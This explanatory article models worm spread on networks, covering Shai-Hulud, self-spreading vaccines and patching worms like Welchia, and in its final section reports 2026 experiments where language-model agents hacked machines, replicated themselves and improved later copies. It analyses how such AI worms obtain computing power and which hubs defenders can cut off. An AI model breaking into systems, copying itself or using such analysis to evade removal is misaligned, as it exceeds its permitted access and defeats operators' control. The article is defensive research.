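Companies can also reinfect themselves. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes cases handled by the security company Sygnia, in which victims internally used the same infected packages they had published to customers. Bringing a rebuilt system back online could restart the infection elsewhere in the company. The report gives no figure for how often this happened. This kind of reinfection resembles an SIS infection on a star, with the company's package store as the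 hub and its build machines as the leaves, so cleaning one machine at a time may never end it.

Sygnia advises stopping the affected build systems, rebuilding them from sources known to be clean, and cancelling the old credentials as well as issuing new ones, because some kinds of credentials keep working after they are replaced. Large companies may have thousands of possibly exposed credentials, and teams without a central record can replace one twice and miss another.

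Old infections can also return from outside. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a known version of the worm reappeared in four npm releases in September 2026, after a gap of 111 days. In November, *Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem That Steals Credentials* (Pandya, 2026) described a descendant in the registry for Ruby, another programming language, where npm's operators cannot withdraw packages.

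Waiting briefly before installing new releases would have avoided most of ChainDrop's infected versions. GitHub's automatic update tool now waits three days by default before proposing a new version, except for security fixes. Like the livestock standstill, the delay leaves time to detect an infection. Security companies scan new releases, so they can detect a worm before it infects other users. StepSecurity flagged ChainDrop's releases within minutes. A worm that stayed hidden for more than three days would still get through.

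The table sets out the networks and the most suitable controls, with administrator accounts in a row of their own.

| How the worm spreads | Network | Likely hubs | Best control |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stored email contacts | People, linked by address books and recent messages | People with large address books who appear in many others, and mailing lists | Screening on mail servers, and protection for the best-connected users |
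| By trying addresses | Almost every vulnerable machine, linked to every other | None, apart from exposed machines that lead into closed networks | Limits on new connections, with patching while they hold the worm back |
| Through shared administrators | Machines on which the same account has rights | Accounts with rights on many machines | Fewer rights per account |
| In software packages | Packages, the machines that install them, and the credentials on those machines | Popular packages, build machines, and credentials that control many packages | Fast withdrawal, cancelled credentials, and a wait before installing new releases |

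## Can the protection itself be made to spread?

A protection that spreads along the same links as an infection will reach hubs early without anyone having to find them, because hubs have so many links. In a large network with the same degrees as the 100-node example, 90% of the nodes have 2 links and 10% have 20. Suppose a harmless virus that leaves immunity passes along each link with probability 0.2. By the percolation method, if the virus takes off, it reaches 88% of the hubs but only 19% of the other nodes, or 26% of all nodes. A dangerous infection that arrives later needs a transmissibility above 0.51 to cause a large outbreak, compared with 0.095 without the virus. Immunizing 26% of nodes at random would raise the threshold only to 0.13.

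*Autonomous Targeting of Infectious Superspreaders Using Engineered Transmissible Therapies* (Metzger, Lloyd-Smith and Weinberger, 2011) proposed a treatment of this kind for HIV. It would be a stripped-down version of the virus that multiplies only in cells also infected with HIV, where it uses up material that HIV needs. The paper's model divided people into four classes of sexual activity, based on African data. In the model, giving the weakest version of the treatment to 1% of people cut HIV prevalence from 29% to 6.5% in 50 years, while giving a conventional vaccine with 50% efficacy to 95% of people cut it only to 18.7%. The treatment had little effect if it could not spread. These are projections for a treatment that did not yet exist, but they show how much of the benefit comes from reaching the most active people.

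### How many doses a spreading vaccine saves

Let Rp be the reproduction number of the pathogen and Rv that of the vaccine. In an evenly mixed population, the pathogen cannot spread once the susceptible share is down to 1/Rp. At that point a vaccinated animal passes the vaccine to Rv/Rp others on average, since only a share 1/Rp of its contacts can still catch it. Those animals pass it on in turn, so each direct dose immunizes 1/(1 − Rv/Rp) animals in all. The share of newborn animals that a campaign must vaccinate directly is therefore

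(1 − 1/Rp)(1 − Rv/Rp)

The first factor is the usual critical share, and the second is the saving from spread.

| Vaccine's reproduction number | Pathogen with Rp = 2 | Rp = 3 | Rp = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (conventional) | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 56% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 47% | 71% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 33% | 63% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 42% |

A vaccine with Rv below 1 dies out when direct vaccination stops. If Rv is 0.9, a single dose in an unprotected population reaches ten animals on average. A vaccine with Rv above 1 can sustain itself, but it still needs to be supplemented by direct vaccination unless Rv is at least as high as Rp, as *Suppressing evolution in genetically engineered systems through repeated supplementation* also finds.

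Developers cannot set Rv in the laboratory, because it depends on the network. A vaccine that passes along each link with probability 0.15 has an Rv of 0.57 on an even random network with an average of 3.8 links per node. On the 100-node example network, which has the same average but includes hubs, Rv is 1.57, so a vaccine designed to die out would keep spreading.

A vaccine that spreads can also protect a population sooner. Nuismer, May and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling epidemics with transmissible vaccines*, calculated that a vaccine with a reproduction number (Rv) of 0.9 could protect a population against influenza in 58% of the time a conventional vaccine needs, and against smallpox in 39%. Those figures assume that vaccination finishes before the epidemic arrives. If both start together, the spreading vaccine cuts the share of people who catch influenza from 58% to 31%, but it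 cuts the share who catch smallpox only from 96.3% to 94.4%, because smallpox has a reproduction number of 6 and spreads too fast for the vaccine to catch up.

These models treat all hosts alike. Varrelman, Basinski and colleagues, in *Transmissible vaccines in heterogeneous populations*, modelled two groups of animals, one of which spreads the pathogen more. When the groups differed strongly and vaccinators could not choose between them, a vaccine that spread best in the same group as the pathogen reduced the direct doses needed by 25%, compared with 15% for a vaccine that spread best in the other group. If vaccinators could choose the best mix of animals, the second vaccine reduced doses by 31% and the first by 25%, because direct doses covered the main spreaders and the second vaccine reached the rest by spreading.

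### The rabbit trial and its successors

Researchers have tried a vaccine of this kind in the wild once, according to National Geographic's *The controversial quest to make a contagious vaccine*. In 1999 (other accounts say 2000), a Spanish team led by José Manuel Sánchez-Vizcaíno tested it on Isla del Aire, a small island with about 300 rabbits. The vaccine was a naturally weakened myxoma virus carrying a gene from the rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, and was meant to protect against both myxomatosis and rabbit haemorrhagic disease.

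*First field trial of a transmissible recombinant vaccine against myxomatosis* (2001) reports that all 76 injected rabbits produced antibodies to both viruses, as did about half of the uninjected rabbits. That means roughly 110 rabbits gained antibodies without an injection, or about 1.5 for each rabbit injected. If the rabbits mixed evenly, the result implies an Rv of about 1.1, though a single trial on a small island cannot establish whether the true value was above or below 1. The trial found no sign of harm, but it measured antibodies, not how many rabbits the vaccine saved. Angulo and Bárcena (2007), in *Towards a unique and transmissible vaccine against myxomatosis and rabbit haemorrhagic disease*, described the steps towards a European licence. The European Medicines Agency declined to grant one, according to the Max Planck Society's *Animal vaccines with self-spreading viruses*.

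The most advanced work since then concerns Lassa fever, which sickens tens of thousands of people a year in West Africa. Most people catch it from the Natal multimammate mouse. These mice have such short lives that it would be hard to vaccinate them with bait as fast as new ones are born. Researchers plan to insert a Lassa virus gene into a cytomegalovirus, a type of herpesvirus that already infects the mice for life and usually infects only one species.

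Nuismer, Remien and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating vectors for the design of a spillover-disrupting Lassa virus transmissible vaccine*, tested 241 mice from around one town in Sierra Leone for three such viruses. They found two, and estimated their reproduction numbers at 2.99 and 1.96. Earlier estimates for Lassa virus in nearby Guinea range from 1.54 to 1.74, so a vaccine built from either virus could in principle eliminate Lassa without further vaccination. This is less certain for the second virus, because its 95% interval starts at 1.58, within the Lassa range. In simulations that began with 1% of mice vaccinated, a vaccine built from the first virus reached half of the population within a year, enough to stop Lassa, while one built from the second reached 12%.

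Those simulations assume that the vaccine can still infect the mice, yet the first virus already infects 72% of them. The two viruses infected the same mice freely, but that does not show that a mouse carrying one virus can catch a modified copy of the same virus. If it cannot, people would have to keep releasing the vaccine. Nuismer and colleagues estimate that coverage would still be about three times that of a conventional vaccine given at the same rate, if the added gene reduces transmission by only 5%.

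Nobody has yet shown that the virus can carry the Lassa gene, produce strong immunity and still spread. *Molecular cloning and host range analysis of three cytomegaloviruses from Mastomys natalensis* reports the preparatory work, in which researchers copied the three viral genomes in an editable form and found a place in one of them for the new gene.

A similar project aims to stop vampire bats from passing on rabies. *One step closer to a transmissible vaccine for rabies virus* (Nuismer, 2022) describes a herpesvirus that circulates in the bats and could carry a rabies gene. Researchers estimated its reproduction number at 6.9, but they identified the virus by a very short stretch of its genome, so they may have counted several viruses as one. This vaccine too was still in development in 2026.

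### Reversion, recall and consent

In 2022 Filippa Lentzos and colleagues objected to the whole approach in *Science*. According to AAAS's *Is risky research eroding norms over release of self-spreading viruses?*, they argued that decades of research had shown that self-spreading, lab-modified viruses are too unpredictable to use outside contained facilities, and that scientists were starting to disregard this. King's College London's *Greater controls are needed to tackle potential risks from lab-made 'self-spreading' viruses* (2022) adds that they warned the consequences could be irreversible.

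The weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine can already pass between people and has sometimes regained its virulence. Lentzos's co-author Edward Rybicki also points to a smallpox vaccine that escaped and now circulates in Brazilian cattle (UCT News, *Alarm sounded over self-spreading vaccine proposals*, 2022).

Developers reply that the newer designs do not weaken a dangerous virus but add a gene to a harmless one. If a mutation deletes the gene, what remains is the virus the animals already had. The cost is then lost protection instead of disease. *Evolution and containment of transmissible recombinant vector vaccines* works out how much. Let r be the rate of reversion multiplied by the average length of a vaccine infection. The share needing direct vaccination becomes

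(1 − 1/Rp)(1 − Rv/Rp + r)

if the reverted virus does not block the vaccine. With Rp = 2, Rv = 0.9 and r = 0.1, the share rises from 28% to 33%, still well below the 50% for a conventional vaccine. Spread stops being an advantage only when r exceeds Rv/Rp, or 0.45 in this case.

This addresses virulence well but recall poorly. Many modellers prefer weakly transmissible vaccines because they disappear when people stop releasing them. The Lassa candidates would not disappear, because they have reproduction numbers well above 1, which is also their appeal. Mice also cross the border between Sierra Leone and Guinea, so one government's decision to release the vaccine could commit its neighbour. In *Developing transmissible vaccines for animal infections*, Streicker, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) propose that developers commit to safeguards from the first design decisions onwards and develop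 vaccines jointly with the people affected. That would improve consent, but it could not make a release reversible.

A more modest option is a vaccine that spreads only one step beyond the treated animal. Nautilus' *Can vaccines for wildlife prevent human pandemics?* describes a paste that researchers put on one bat's fur and that other bats swallow when they groom that bat. The paste cannot multiply, so it cannot evolve or spread indefinitely. In models by Nuismer and James Bull, it could still immunize enough bats to eliminate some pathogens.

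### Worms that patch

Programmers have released self-spreading protection without asking computer owners for permission. On 11 August 2003 a worm called Blaster began to spread through a flaw in Windows for which Microsoft had issued a patch in July. A week later another worm, Welchia, entered computers through the same flaw, removed Blaster and installed the patch.

Welchia did serious damage. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explains that when too many computers in one company fetched the patch at once, the traffic brought down the network. The US Navy had been testing the patch and was about to install it when Welchia slowed web services on 50,000 of its computers almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). A Navy official called it "an unintentional denial-of-service attack" in Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003). (The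 Navy later denied that the network had gone offline, as IT World Canada reported.)

The next month Welchia got into the system that the State Department used to screen visa applicants. ESJ's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003) reports that for a time the US could not issue visas anywhere in the world. In *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003), the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver had already called the Navy's experience "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

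Others tried again with home devices, which their owners rarely update. Symantec reported in 2015 that a program called Wifatch had entered tens of thousands of devices, mostly routers. It removed other malware and left a message advising the owner to change passwords and update the device. Hajime appeared in October 2016, soon after Mirai, a worm that used such devices to attack websites. Hajime blocked some of the routes Mirai used, and by April 2017 Kaspersky had counted almost 300,000 devices running Hajime.

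Neither program was seen attacking anyone, but owners had to rely on the unknown authors' own statements about what they intended. Hajime's author could have added an attack at any time. Hajime's protection also vanished when a device restarted, leaving the device open to whichever worm reached it first.

### How much of a head start a patching worm needs

Suppose a harmful worm and a patching worm both try random addresses at the same speed, and each locks the other out of the machines it takes. If S is the number of machines still open, I the number infected and P the number patched, then

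dI/dt = aIS and dP/dt = aPS

where a is the same constant for both. In any period I and P grow by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes. Whoever is ahead when the second worm starts stays ahead by that ratio until no open machines are left. The table applies this to a harmful worm that doubles every 37 minutes, as Code Red did, with each worm starting from one machine.

| Release of the patching worm | Machines the harmful worm takes |
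|---|---|
| 4 hours earlier | 1% |
| 1 hour earlier | 24% |
| At the same time | 50% |
| 1 hour later | 75% |
| 6 hours later | 99.9% |

Doubling the patching worm's speed does not make up for a late start. If it were released six hours late among Code Red's 359,000 targets, the malicious worm would still infect 73% of them, and each copy of the patching worm would generate twice as much traffic. A patching worm that can also clean infected machines, as Welchia did, eventually secures every machine, but at equal speeds it stays six hours behind the malicious worm, and 93% of machines are infected at the peak. Anyone able to release a patching worm four hours early already has a patch and could offer it to the machines' owners instead.

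If protection wears off, as Hajime's did, it must keep a higher spreading rate than the infection, not just start earlier. B. Aditya Prakash and colleagues showed in 2012 that when two SIS contagions exclude each other completely on the same network, the one with the higher spreading rate eventually drives out the other.

In 2005 Jacob Goldenberg, Yuval Shavitt, Eran Shir and Sorin Solomon proposed a way to help a defence that starts after the virus catch up. They would scatter decoy computers, called honeypots, across the network and join them by dedicated links that the virus cannot use. When the virus reaches one honeypot, it prepares a defence and sends it to all the others, and they spread it outwards at the same time.

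A rough calculation shows how much the dedicated links between honeypots contribute. With 5,000 honeypots among a million machines, a virus that picks targets at random infects about 200 machines before it hits one. If that honeypot spread the defence alone, it would be one source against 200 infected machines and would save 0.5% of the network. If the links let all 5,000 start together, they outnumber the infected machines 25 to 1, and the virus gets about 4%. With the same share of honeypots among 100 million machines, the virus gets only 0.04%, because there are 100 times as many honeypots but still about 200 early infections. The scheme depends on producing a correct defence almost instantly and on keeping attackers off the links, which would give them the same advantage.

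Protection can also act locally without copying itself. In *Eradicating Computer Viruses on Networks* (2012), protected computers help infected neighbours recover. Suppose that infection passes along a link at rate b, that a protected machine cleans an infected neighbour at rate h, and that machines never recover otherwise. If a share g of machines is protected at random, an infected machine with k links infects others at up to the rate bk(1 − g) and is cleaned at the rate hkg. The k cancels, and in the mean-field equations the infection dies out if

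g > b/(b + h)

When the rates are equal, protecting half of the machines is enough, however large the hubs are, because a hub's many links also bring it more help. Without this help, random protection would have to cover every machine. This is a more realistic way to spread protection than a worm within a single organization, which can authorize its machines to clean each other.

### Updates and remote clean-ups

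An automatic update reaches every machine directly from its maker, so it does not have to spread from neighbour to neighbour. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani attributed the long lives of early computer viruses partly to users deciding for themselves when to update their antivirus software, which amounts to random immunization. Automatic updates remove most of that choice but may still miss some machines at random. If they cover 95% of machines, they raise the mean-field threshold twentyfold. On the million-node network with γ = 2.5, the threshold is then still only 0.067, so hubs need separate checks that they have the update.

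A central supplier can also decide where protection goes first. *Resilience of Networks to Spreading Computer Viruses* (2024) presents an algorithm for dividing a limited number of antivirus licences among regions before and during an attack.

Central updates can do harm on a larger scale than Welchia did. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company knew what it had sent and withdrew it after 78 minutes, though many of the crashed machines needed repair by hand. Someone who releases a worm usually can't withdraw it.

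Police have begun to remove malicious software from some infected machines when no supplier or owner will act. PlugX is a program that hackers backed by China used to control other people's computers. The security company Sekoia found one of its control servers in September 2023, and French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. French police and the FBI then removed PlugX using its own self-delete command. The US Justice Department says that the FBI first tested the command to confirm that it didn't affect other functions, obtained nine warrants, and had cleaned about 4,258 US computers and networks by January 2025. Internet providers notified the owners. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that operations in ten countries targeted another 5,539 addresses.

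The control server was a hub linked to every infected machine that reported to it, so whoever took it over could clean those machines without spreading anything. But a cleaned machine is not immune and can be infected again. The method also fails if a worm has no central server or does not accept a delete command.

AI agents could shorten the wait for a patch. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, held by the US defence research agency DARPA in August 2025, automated systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and fixed 43. Some proposals would let such agents search a whole network and repair the flaws they find. Like earlier defences, an agent could either copy itself from machine to machine or work from a central point. An agent that copies itself has Welchia's problems of traffic, testing and consent. A central agent avoids these problems but needs administrator rights on every machine it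 repairs, so its account becomes the largest hub in the network and needs the strictest protection.

### When spreading beats protecting hubs directly

If the hubs are known and reachable, protecting them directly involves fewer nodes and is easier to stop. In the 100-node example, immunizing eight hubs prevents an epidemic at λ = 0.25, while the spreading virus at the start of this section infects 26 nodes for a similar result. For computers, a supplier, an employer or a court can usually reach the machines that matter, so there is rarely a good case for a patching worm.

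Stauffer and Barbosa, in *A Dissemination Strategy for Immunizing Scale-Free Networks*, describe a method for networks whose full structure is unknown. Nodes pass a vaccine on by a rule that uses only local information. In some scenarios, this made the network practically invulnerable while only a small share of the nodes received the vaccine. The method works only if nodes pass the vaccine on, which computers can do if their owners agree.

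The case for a self-spreading vaccine is strongest in wild animals. Varrelman and colleagues applied their model to Sin Nombre virus, which is carried by deer mice and spread more by males than by females. In the model, when supplies were limited, a conventional vaccine had to go mainly to males to keep the virus out, whereas a spreading one worked even when vaccinators could not choose which mice received it. A spreading vaccine still depends on contact between animals, and its effect in the field is uncertain. *Design of field trials for the evaluation of transmissible vaccines* proposes trials that compare infections among animals vaccinated directly, those that caught the vaccine from others, and those it never reached.

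## How would network structure shape the spread of AI systems that copy themselves?

The Code Red worm could spread from any machine it infected. An AI worm is directed by a language model running on machines it has taken over, and most machines have too little computing power to run that model. The worm therefore depends on two networks, one along which it spreads and one that supplies it with computing power. Researchers tested such worms in 2026, but only on small networks where no machine was a hub for spreading, so the case for protecting hubs against them is still theoretical.

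### What the experiments measured

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe the most extensive test in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They released an AI worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, each seeded with at least one known flaw, and let it run for seven days without human help. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and the longest chains of copying reached seven generations. Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but when one copy failed, others tried again.

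The worm took about five days to reach half of the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the language model. By comparison, the Slammer worm reached 90% of its targets in ten minutes. The number of copies grew linearly at first, rather than exponentially, and then levelled off, so the runs do not give a doubling time.

A month earlier, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, had reported that a freely available model broke into a server and set up a working copy of itself in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse. In one run, it spread through a chain of three more machines in 2 hours 41 minutes. In 2025, a group at Fudan University had shown the copying step alone, which succeeded 70% of the time for a model that already had access to the target. Progress has been fast. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues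 had tested five leading models on the separate skills involved and found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models were improving rapidly.

On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes, with the number of copies doubling over a period of days. In their main test, a larger model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight machines on a network of simulated Android devices in four of five trials. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the past rate.

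That test left out much of the difficulty. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the devices required no login and were too small to run GLM-5.2, which ran on a separate server. The devices received a much smaller model, so the trials did not show that a new copy could keep spreading by itself. In Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026), the software executive Gregory Kurtzer objects that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". Zhou and Freeman themselves call the result an upper bound on success with real devices.

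The other experiments also used easy targets. Each server in Air and colleagues' study had one simple flaw and no further defences, and the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly criticises the study for its easy targets in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Guan and colleagues' network had no security software. These are good reasons to expect slower spread on well-run networks, but weaker reasons to expect it on neglected ones.

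None of the experiments can show whether protecting highly connected machines would help. Every machine in Guan and colleagues' network could reach every other, so each had 32 links. Air and colleagues arranged their machines in a chain, with one new target at each step.

### Infection links and supply links

A node is again a computer. An infection link runs from one computer to another if a copy on the first could install a working copy on the second. A computer recovers when somebody cleans it up by removing the copy, rebuilding the machine or disconnecting it for good.

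A supply link goes from a machine that runs the language model to a machine that uses it. The language model in Guan and colleagues' design needs a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Infected machines without such a GPU send their requests to infected machines that have one, called GPU hosts here. Five of the 33 machines were designated as GPU hosts.

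Cutting a supply link can stop a machine from infecting others without removing the worm, because the program left on the machine has no model to direct it. A map of infection links alone would not show this way of controlling the worm.

Guan and colleagues' main runs did not test how well the worm would survive such cuts. They had too few GPUs to equip every simulated network, so they ran the model on a shared pool outside the networks. Each copy sent its requests back along the chain of infected machines to the first one, which forwarded them to the pool. Disconnecting the first machine would therefore have cut every copy off from the model. The worm is designed so that copies switch to another GPU host if they lose one, and the paper's claim that it has no single point of failure applies to that design, not to these runs. In a separate test with real GPUs, where the worm started with full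 access to the machines, it set up its model and a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

If computing limits the spread, GPU hosts act like a core group. Suppose that one GPU host provides enough computing for one new copy a day, and that the worm chooses targets at random from a large network in which 5 machines in 33 are GPU hosts. If a GPU host stays infected for ten days, it supports ten new copies, of which 1.5 are on other GPU hosts. The remaining 8.5 use computing but add none. The reproduction number that decides whether the worm persists is therefore

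R0 = 10 × 5/33 = 1.5

If the worm wastes computing power trying to infect immune machines, defenders can bring R0 down to 1 by immunizing 34% of the GPU hosts, which is 5% of all machines. If they chose machines at random, they would have to immunize 34% of all machines. They could also clean each GPU host within 6.6 days on average and leave the other machines for later, since their supply would eventually run out.

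The result changes if the computing comes from outside the infected population. Suppose an outside server supports three new copies a day, however many already exist. If defenders remove each copy after two days on average, the number settles at about six. Faster clean-up lowers that number, but the infection continues until somebody cuts off the server or removes the last copy.

Limited computing power also affects which machines count as hubs. If each attack takes hundreds of requests to a model, a machine that can reach 10,000 others but has little computing power can attack only a few of them at a time. A machine with few links but much more computing power may then be more dangerous.

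Limited computing power may also partly explain why the worm spread linearly. Each run could process about ten requests at a time, roughly half the number of copies present at the end. But the machines that were easiest to infect also tended to be infected first, which would slow growth even with unlimited computing power. As GPUs and models become more efficient, computing power will limit the spread less, and the number of infection links will matter more.

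### How fast clean-up has to be

Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days if nobody removes any. While most suitable machines are still uninfected, each copy produces new ones at a rate of (ln 2)/3 = 0.231 a day, or one every 4.3 days. That interval is longer than the doubling time because new copies start copying themselves before the three days are up.

If defenders remove a copy after D days on average, the number of copies, n, follows

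dn/dt = (0.231 − 1/D)n

R0 is 0.231 × D, so the population shrinks if D is less than 4.3 days. The table shows how much difference it makes to keep D well below that threshold.

| Average time until removal | Number of copies | Time for 10,000 copies to fall to one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | doubles every 5.3 days | does not fall |
| 4.3 days | stays the same | does not fall |
| 3 days | halves every 6.8 days | 90 days |
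| 2 days | halves every 2.6 days | 34 days |
| 1 day | halves every 0.9 days | 12 days |

The average can be misleading because a few slow cases can raise it a lot. If defenders remove nine copies in ten after one day but the tenth lasts 40 days, the average is 4.9 days and the worm keeps growing. Household devices could easily be those slow cases, since few owners would notice a television box running anything unusual.

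The worm may also get better at copying itself. In one of Zhou and Freeman's tests, small models left later copies notes on how to set up a model on a device. According to Nolan, first-generation copies succeeded 45% of the time, and the best later generation reached 84%. If each copy made two attempts before removal and setup was the only obstacle, R0 would rise from 0.9 to almost 1.7, and an outbreak that seemed to be dying out could start to grow.

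### How hubs change the calculation

A doubling time measured on an even network does not apply to one with hubs. Suppose first that the worm has enough computing to use every link in a large network with the degrees of the 100-node example, where 90% of machines have 2 links and 10% have 20. Its infection rate per link would give a three-day doubling time on an even network with the same average of 3.8 links. In the mean-field theory, the number of copies on the network with hubs doubles in about one day, and to stop the spread, the average copy has to be removed within 1.4 days instead of 4.3.

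Defenders do not have to clean every machine equally fast, though. If machines with k links stay infected for Dₖ days on average, and β is the rate of infection per link, then

R0 = (β/⟨k⟩) Σ k²P(k)Dₖ

Each machine counts in proportion to the square of its degree multiplied by the time it stays infected. Hubs contribute 40 of the 43.6 that make up ⟨k²⟩, so their clean-up time decides almost everything:

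| Ordinary machines cleaned after | Hubs must be cleaned within |
|---|---|
| No time at all | 1.6 days |
| 1.4 days | 1.4 days |
| 10 days | 16 hours |
| 17 days | No time at all (the hubs must be immune) |

Making the hubs immune gives defenders over two weeks to clean the ordinary machines, while cleaning the ordinary machines instantly gives them only a few more hours to clean the hubs.

If computing is scarce, targeting hubs still helps, but much less, and the other machines are no longer nearly irrelevant. Suppose every copy attacks the same number of machines, regardless of how many it can reach, so the doubling time is three days on this network too. Hubs still receive 53% of new infections but no longer infect more machines than others do. Making hubs immune extends the time allowed for the other machines from 4.3 days to 9, because more than half of all attacks then fail.

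### Why a patched machine may not be immune

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so a machine becomes immune to it once the flaws they exploit are patched, as in the SIR model. Guan and colleagues' worm instead looks for whatever weakness each machine has, so a machine that has been cleaned and patched may be susceptible again through another flaw, as in the SIS model.

Repeated attempts make partial protection less effective. If a patch lowers each attempt's chance of success from 44% to 10%, the machine still has a 65% chance of infection over ten independent attempts. Copies in the experiment also shared passwords they had found, so a rebuilt machine that keeps its old password could be infected again from elsewhere in the network.

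A fully patched machine may become vulnerable again when a new flaw is found. In Guan and colleagues' runs, the worm used published information about flaws to take control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines. Those flaws had become public only after the model's training ended. If patching protects a machine only until the next flaw appears, it gives temporary immunity, which does not restore an epidemic threshold on large power-law networks with fixed links.

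The move from SIR to SIS is still an inference, because nobody cleaned or patched any machines during these runs. Attempts are also not independent, since a method that fails once often fails again. After seven days, an average of about 13 of the 33 machines had no copy, although every machine had a flaw that could have let the worm in. Closing the easiest route could therefore protect many machines in practice, at least against current models.

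If reinfection is common, clean-up that is slightly too slow leaves a lasting infection. With a three-day doubling time and removal after five days, R0 is 1.16. Under SIS on an even network, the infection would level off at about 13% of the susceptible machines, while under SIR the worm would eventually run out of machines to infect. Defenders would do better to clean connected machines together, change their passwords, and keep them disconnected until the whole group is clean. Removing unneeded software and access rights closes several routes at once, including some that nobody has found yet. Patching agents could speed up the repairs, although their own access would need strict protection.

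### The likely hubs and their protections

The table lists five candidate hubs. Their role in a real outbreak is inferred from earlier worms and from how the experimental ones worked.

| Candidate hub | What it could provide | Protection it allows | Main weakness of that protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU hosts | Computing for themselves and other infected machines | Early patching, isolation from ordinary machines, and checks on which models are running | Smaller models need less powerful hardware |
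| Model repositories | Copies of the language model | Download limits, and alerts when an unexpected machine fetches a model | Infected machines can copy the model to each other |
| Hosted model services | Computing through stolen accounts | Cancelling accounts and refusing requests | A worm with its own model does not need them |
| Package registries | Software needed to run a model, or infected packages | Withdrawing infected packages, and delaying new releases | Legitimate packages have to remain available |
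| Identity systems | Passwords and access rights that work on many machines | Fewer rights per account, frequent changes of credentials, and repeated checks of who is asking for access | Some flaws let a worm in without a password |

GPU hosts and identity systems look like the best hubs to protect first. Most organizations have few GPU hosts, and a worm that lost access to them could lose its copies on many other machines. An ordinary office might have no GPU hosts, so the worm would need to reach GPUs outside the organization through a connection that a firewall could block.

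Identity systems create infection links when, for example, machines share an administrator account. In Guan and colleagues' network, passwords found on some machines gave access to others. Giving each machine its own password removes those routes, even if no one knows which machine the worm will reach first.

Guan and colleagues also recommend dividing networks into small segments. Three separate groups of 11 machines would have 165 pairs that can reach each other, compared with 528 pairs in one group of 33. A worm that started in one group could infect at most 11 machines unless a machine connected that group to another. Machines that belong to several groups, such as those used for administration, would be hubs or bridges even if the original network had none.

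Model repositories are a weaker point of control. Some of Air and colleagues' agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public repository, without being told to. But in most successful runs the model came directly from the attacking machine. Blocking downloads would remove a shortcut and perhaps a signal for defenders, but it wouldn't stop copying that had already begun.

Hosted model services are easier to shut off because a provider can cancel an account. Guan and colleagues left them out to show that a worm could work without them. They add that a future worm could use stolen accounts to get more computing power. A provider could then cut off every copy that depended on a particular account, but copies that ran their own model would continue.

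Package registries may be supply hubs even when every package in them is clean, because setting up a model requires a lot of other software. Guan and colleagues simulated downloads of this software but did not test attacks through the software supply chain. The best evidence on infected packages still comes from worms such as Shai-Hulud. A registry can do little to stop AI systems from using clean packages to copy themselves, since it cannot withdraw software that millions of other users need.

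### Data centres and television boxes

The strongest argument for hub control is that computing is unevenly distributed. In the television-box experiment, 15 boxes together ran a model with 26 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) at 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report on the experiment, relays an estimate that two million hijacked boxes could run about 133,000 copies, but that their combined computing would equal only about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs. At the speed measured in the experiment, the total would be even smaller. Five servers with eight such GPUs each could therefore give a worm as much computing as two million boxes.

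At that speed, a copy on the boxes would take three days to generate 100,000 tokens. If taking over another 15 boxes required that much text, doubling would take days even if every attempt succeeded.

Splitting a model across devices also makes each copy fragile. If a copy needs all 15 of its boxes to run, each box has to stay infected for about 65 days on average for the copy to last 4.3 days. Owners who unplug or switch off their boxes could therefore end many copies without knowing it. A worm might get around this by keeping spare boxes or replacing lost ones. Models that fit on one device would avoid the problem.

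Critics also point to the size of the models. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. This is a better argument that copying can be detected than that it is impossible. A model with 27 billion parameters, like the one in Air and colleagues' three-step chain, takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it takes about seven minutes at one gigabit per second, or six hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Each step in Air and colleagues' chain took less than an hour, including the break-in.

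In Guan and colleagues' design, only GPU hosts need the model. Copies on other machines run a much smaller program and connect to a GPU host. A search for large, unexplained transfers would therefore tend to find the supply hubs, but it could miss most of the infected machines.

The number of GPUs somewhat weakens the case for protecting hubs. Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them large enough to run the model used in their study. These GPUs probably belong to far fewer owners, and many are in monitored data centres, but protecting all of them is a much larger task than protecting a handful of hubs. As with any targeted programme, the few that defenders miss could sustain the worm.

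Protecting hubs would help even less against a worm that finds household devices by trying Internet addresses, because it spreads on a fairly even network with no hubs. Zhou and Freeman warn that a worm running entirely on such devices would have no central point to shut off. They also report that a model with nine billion parameters set up another model on eight of the nine types of hardware they tested, so variety among devices may not be much of an obstacle.

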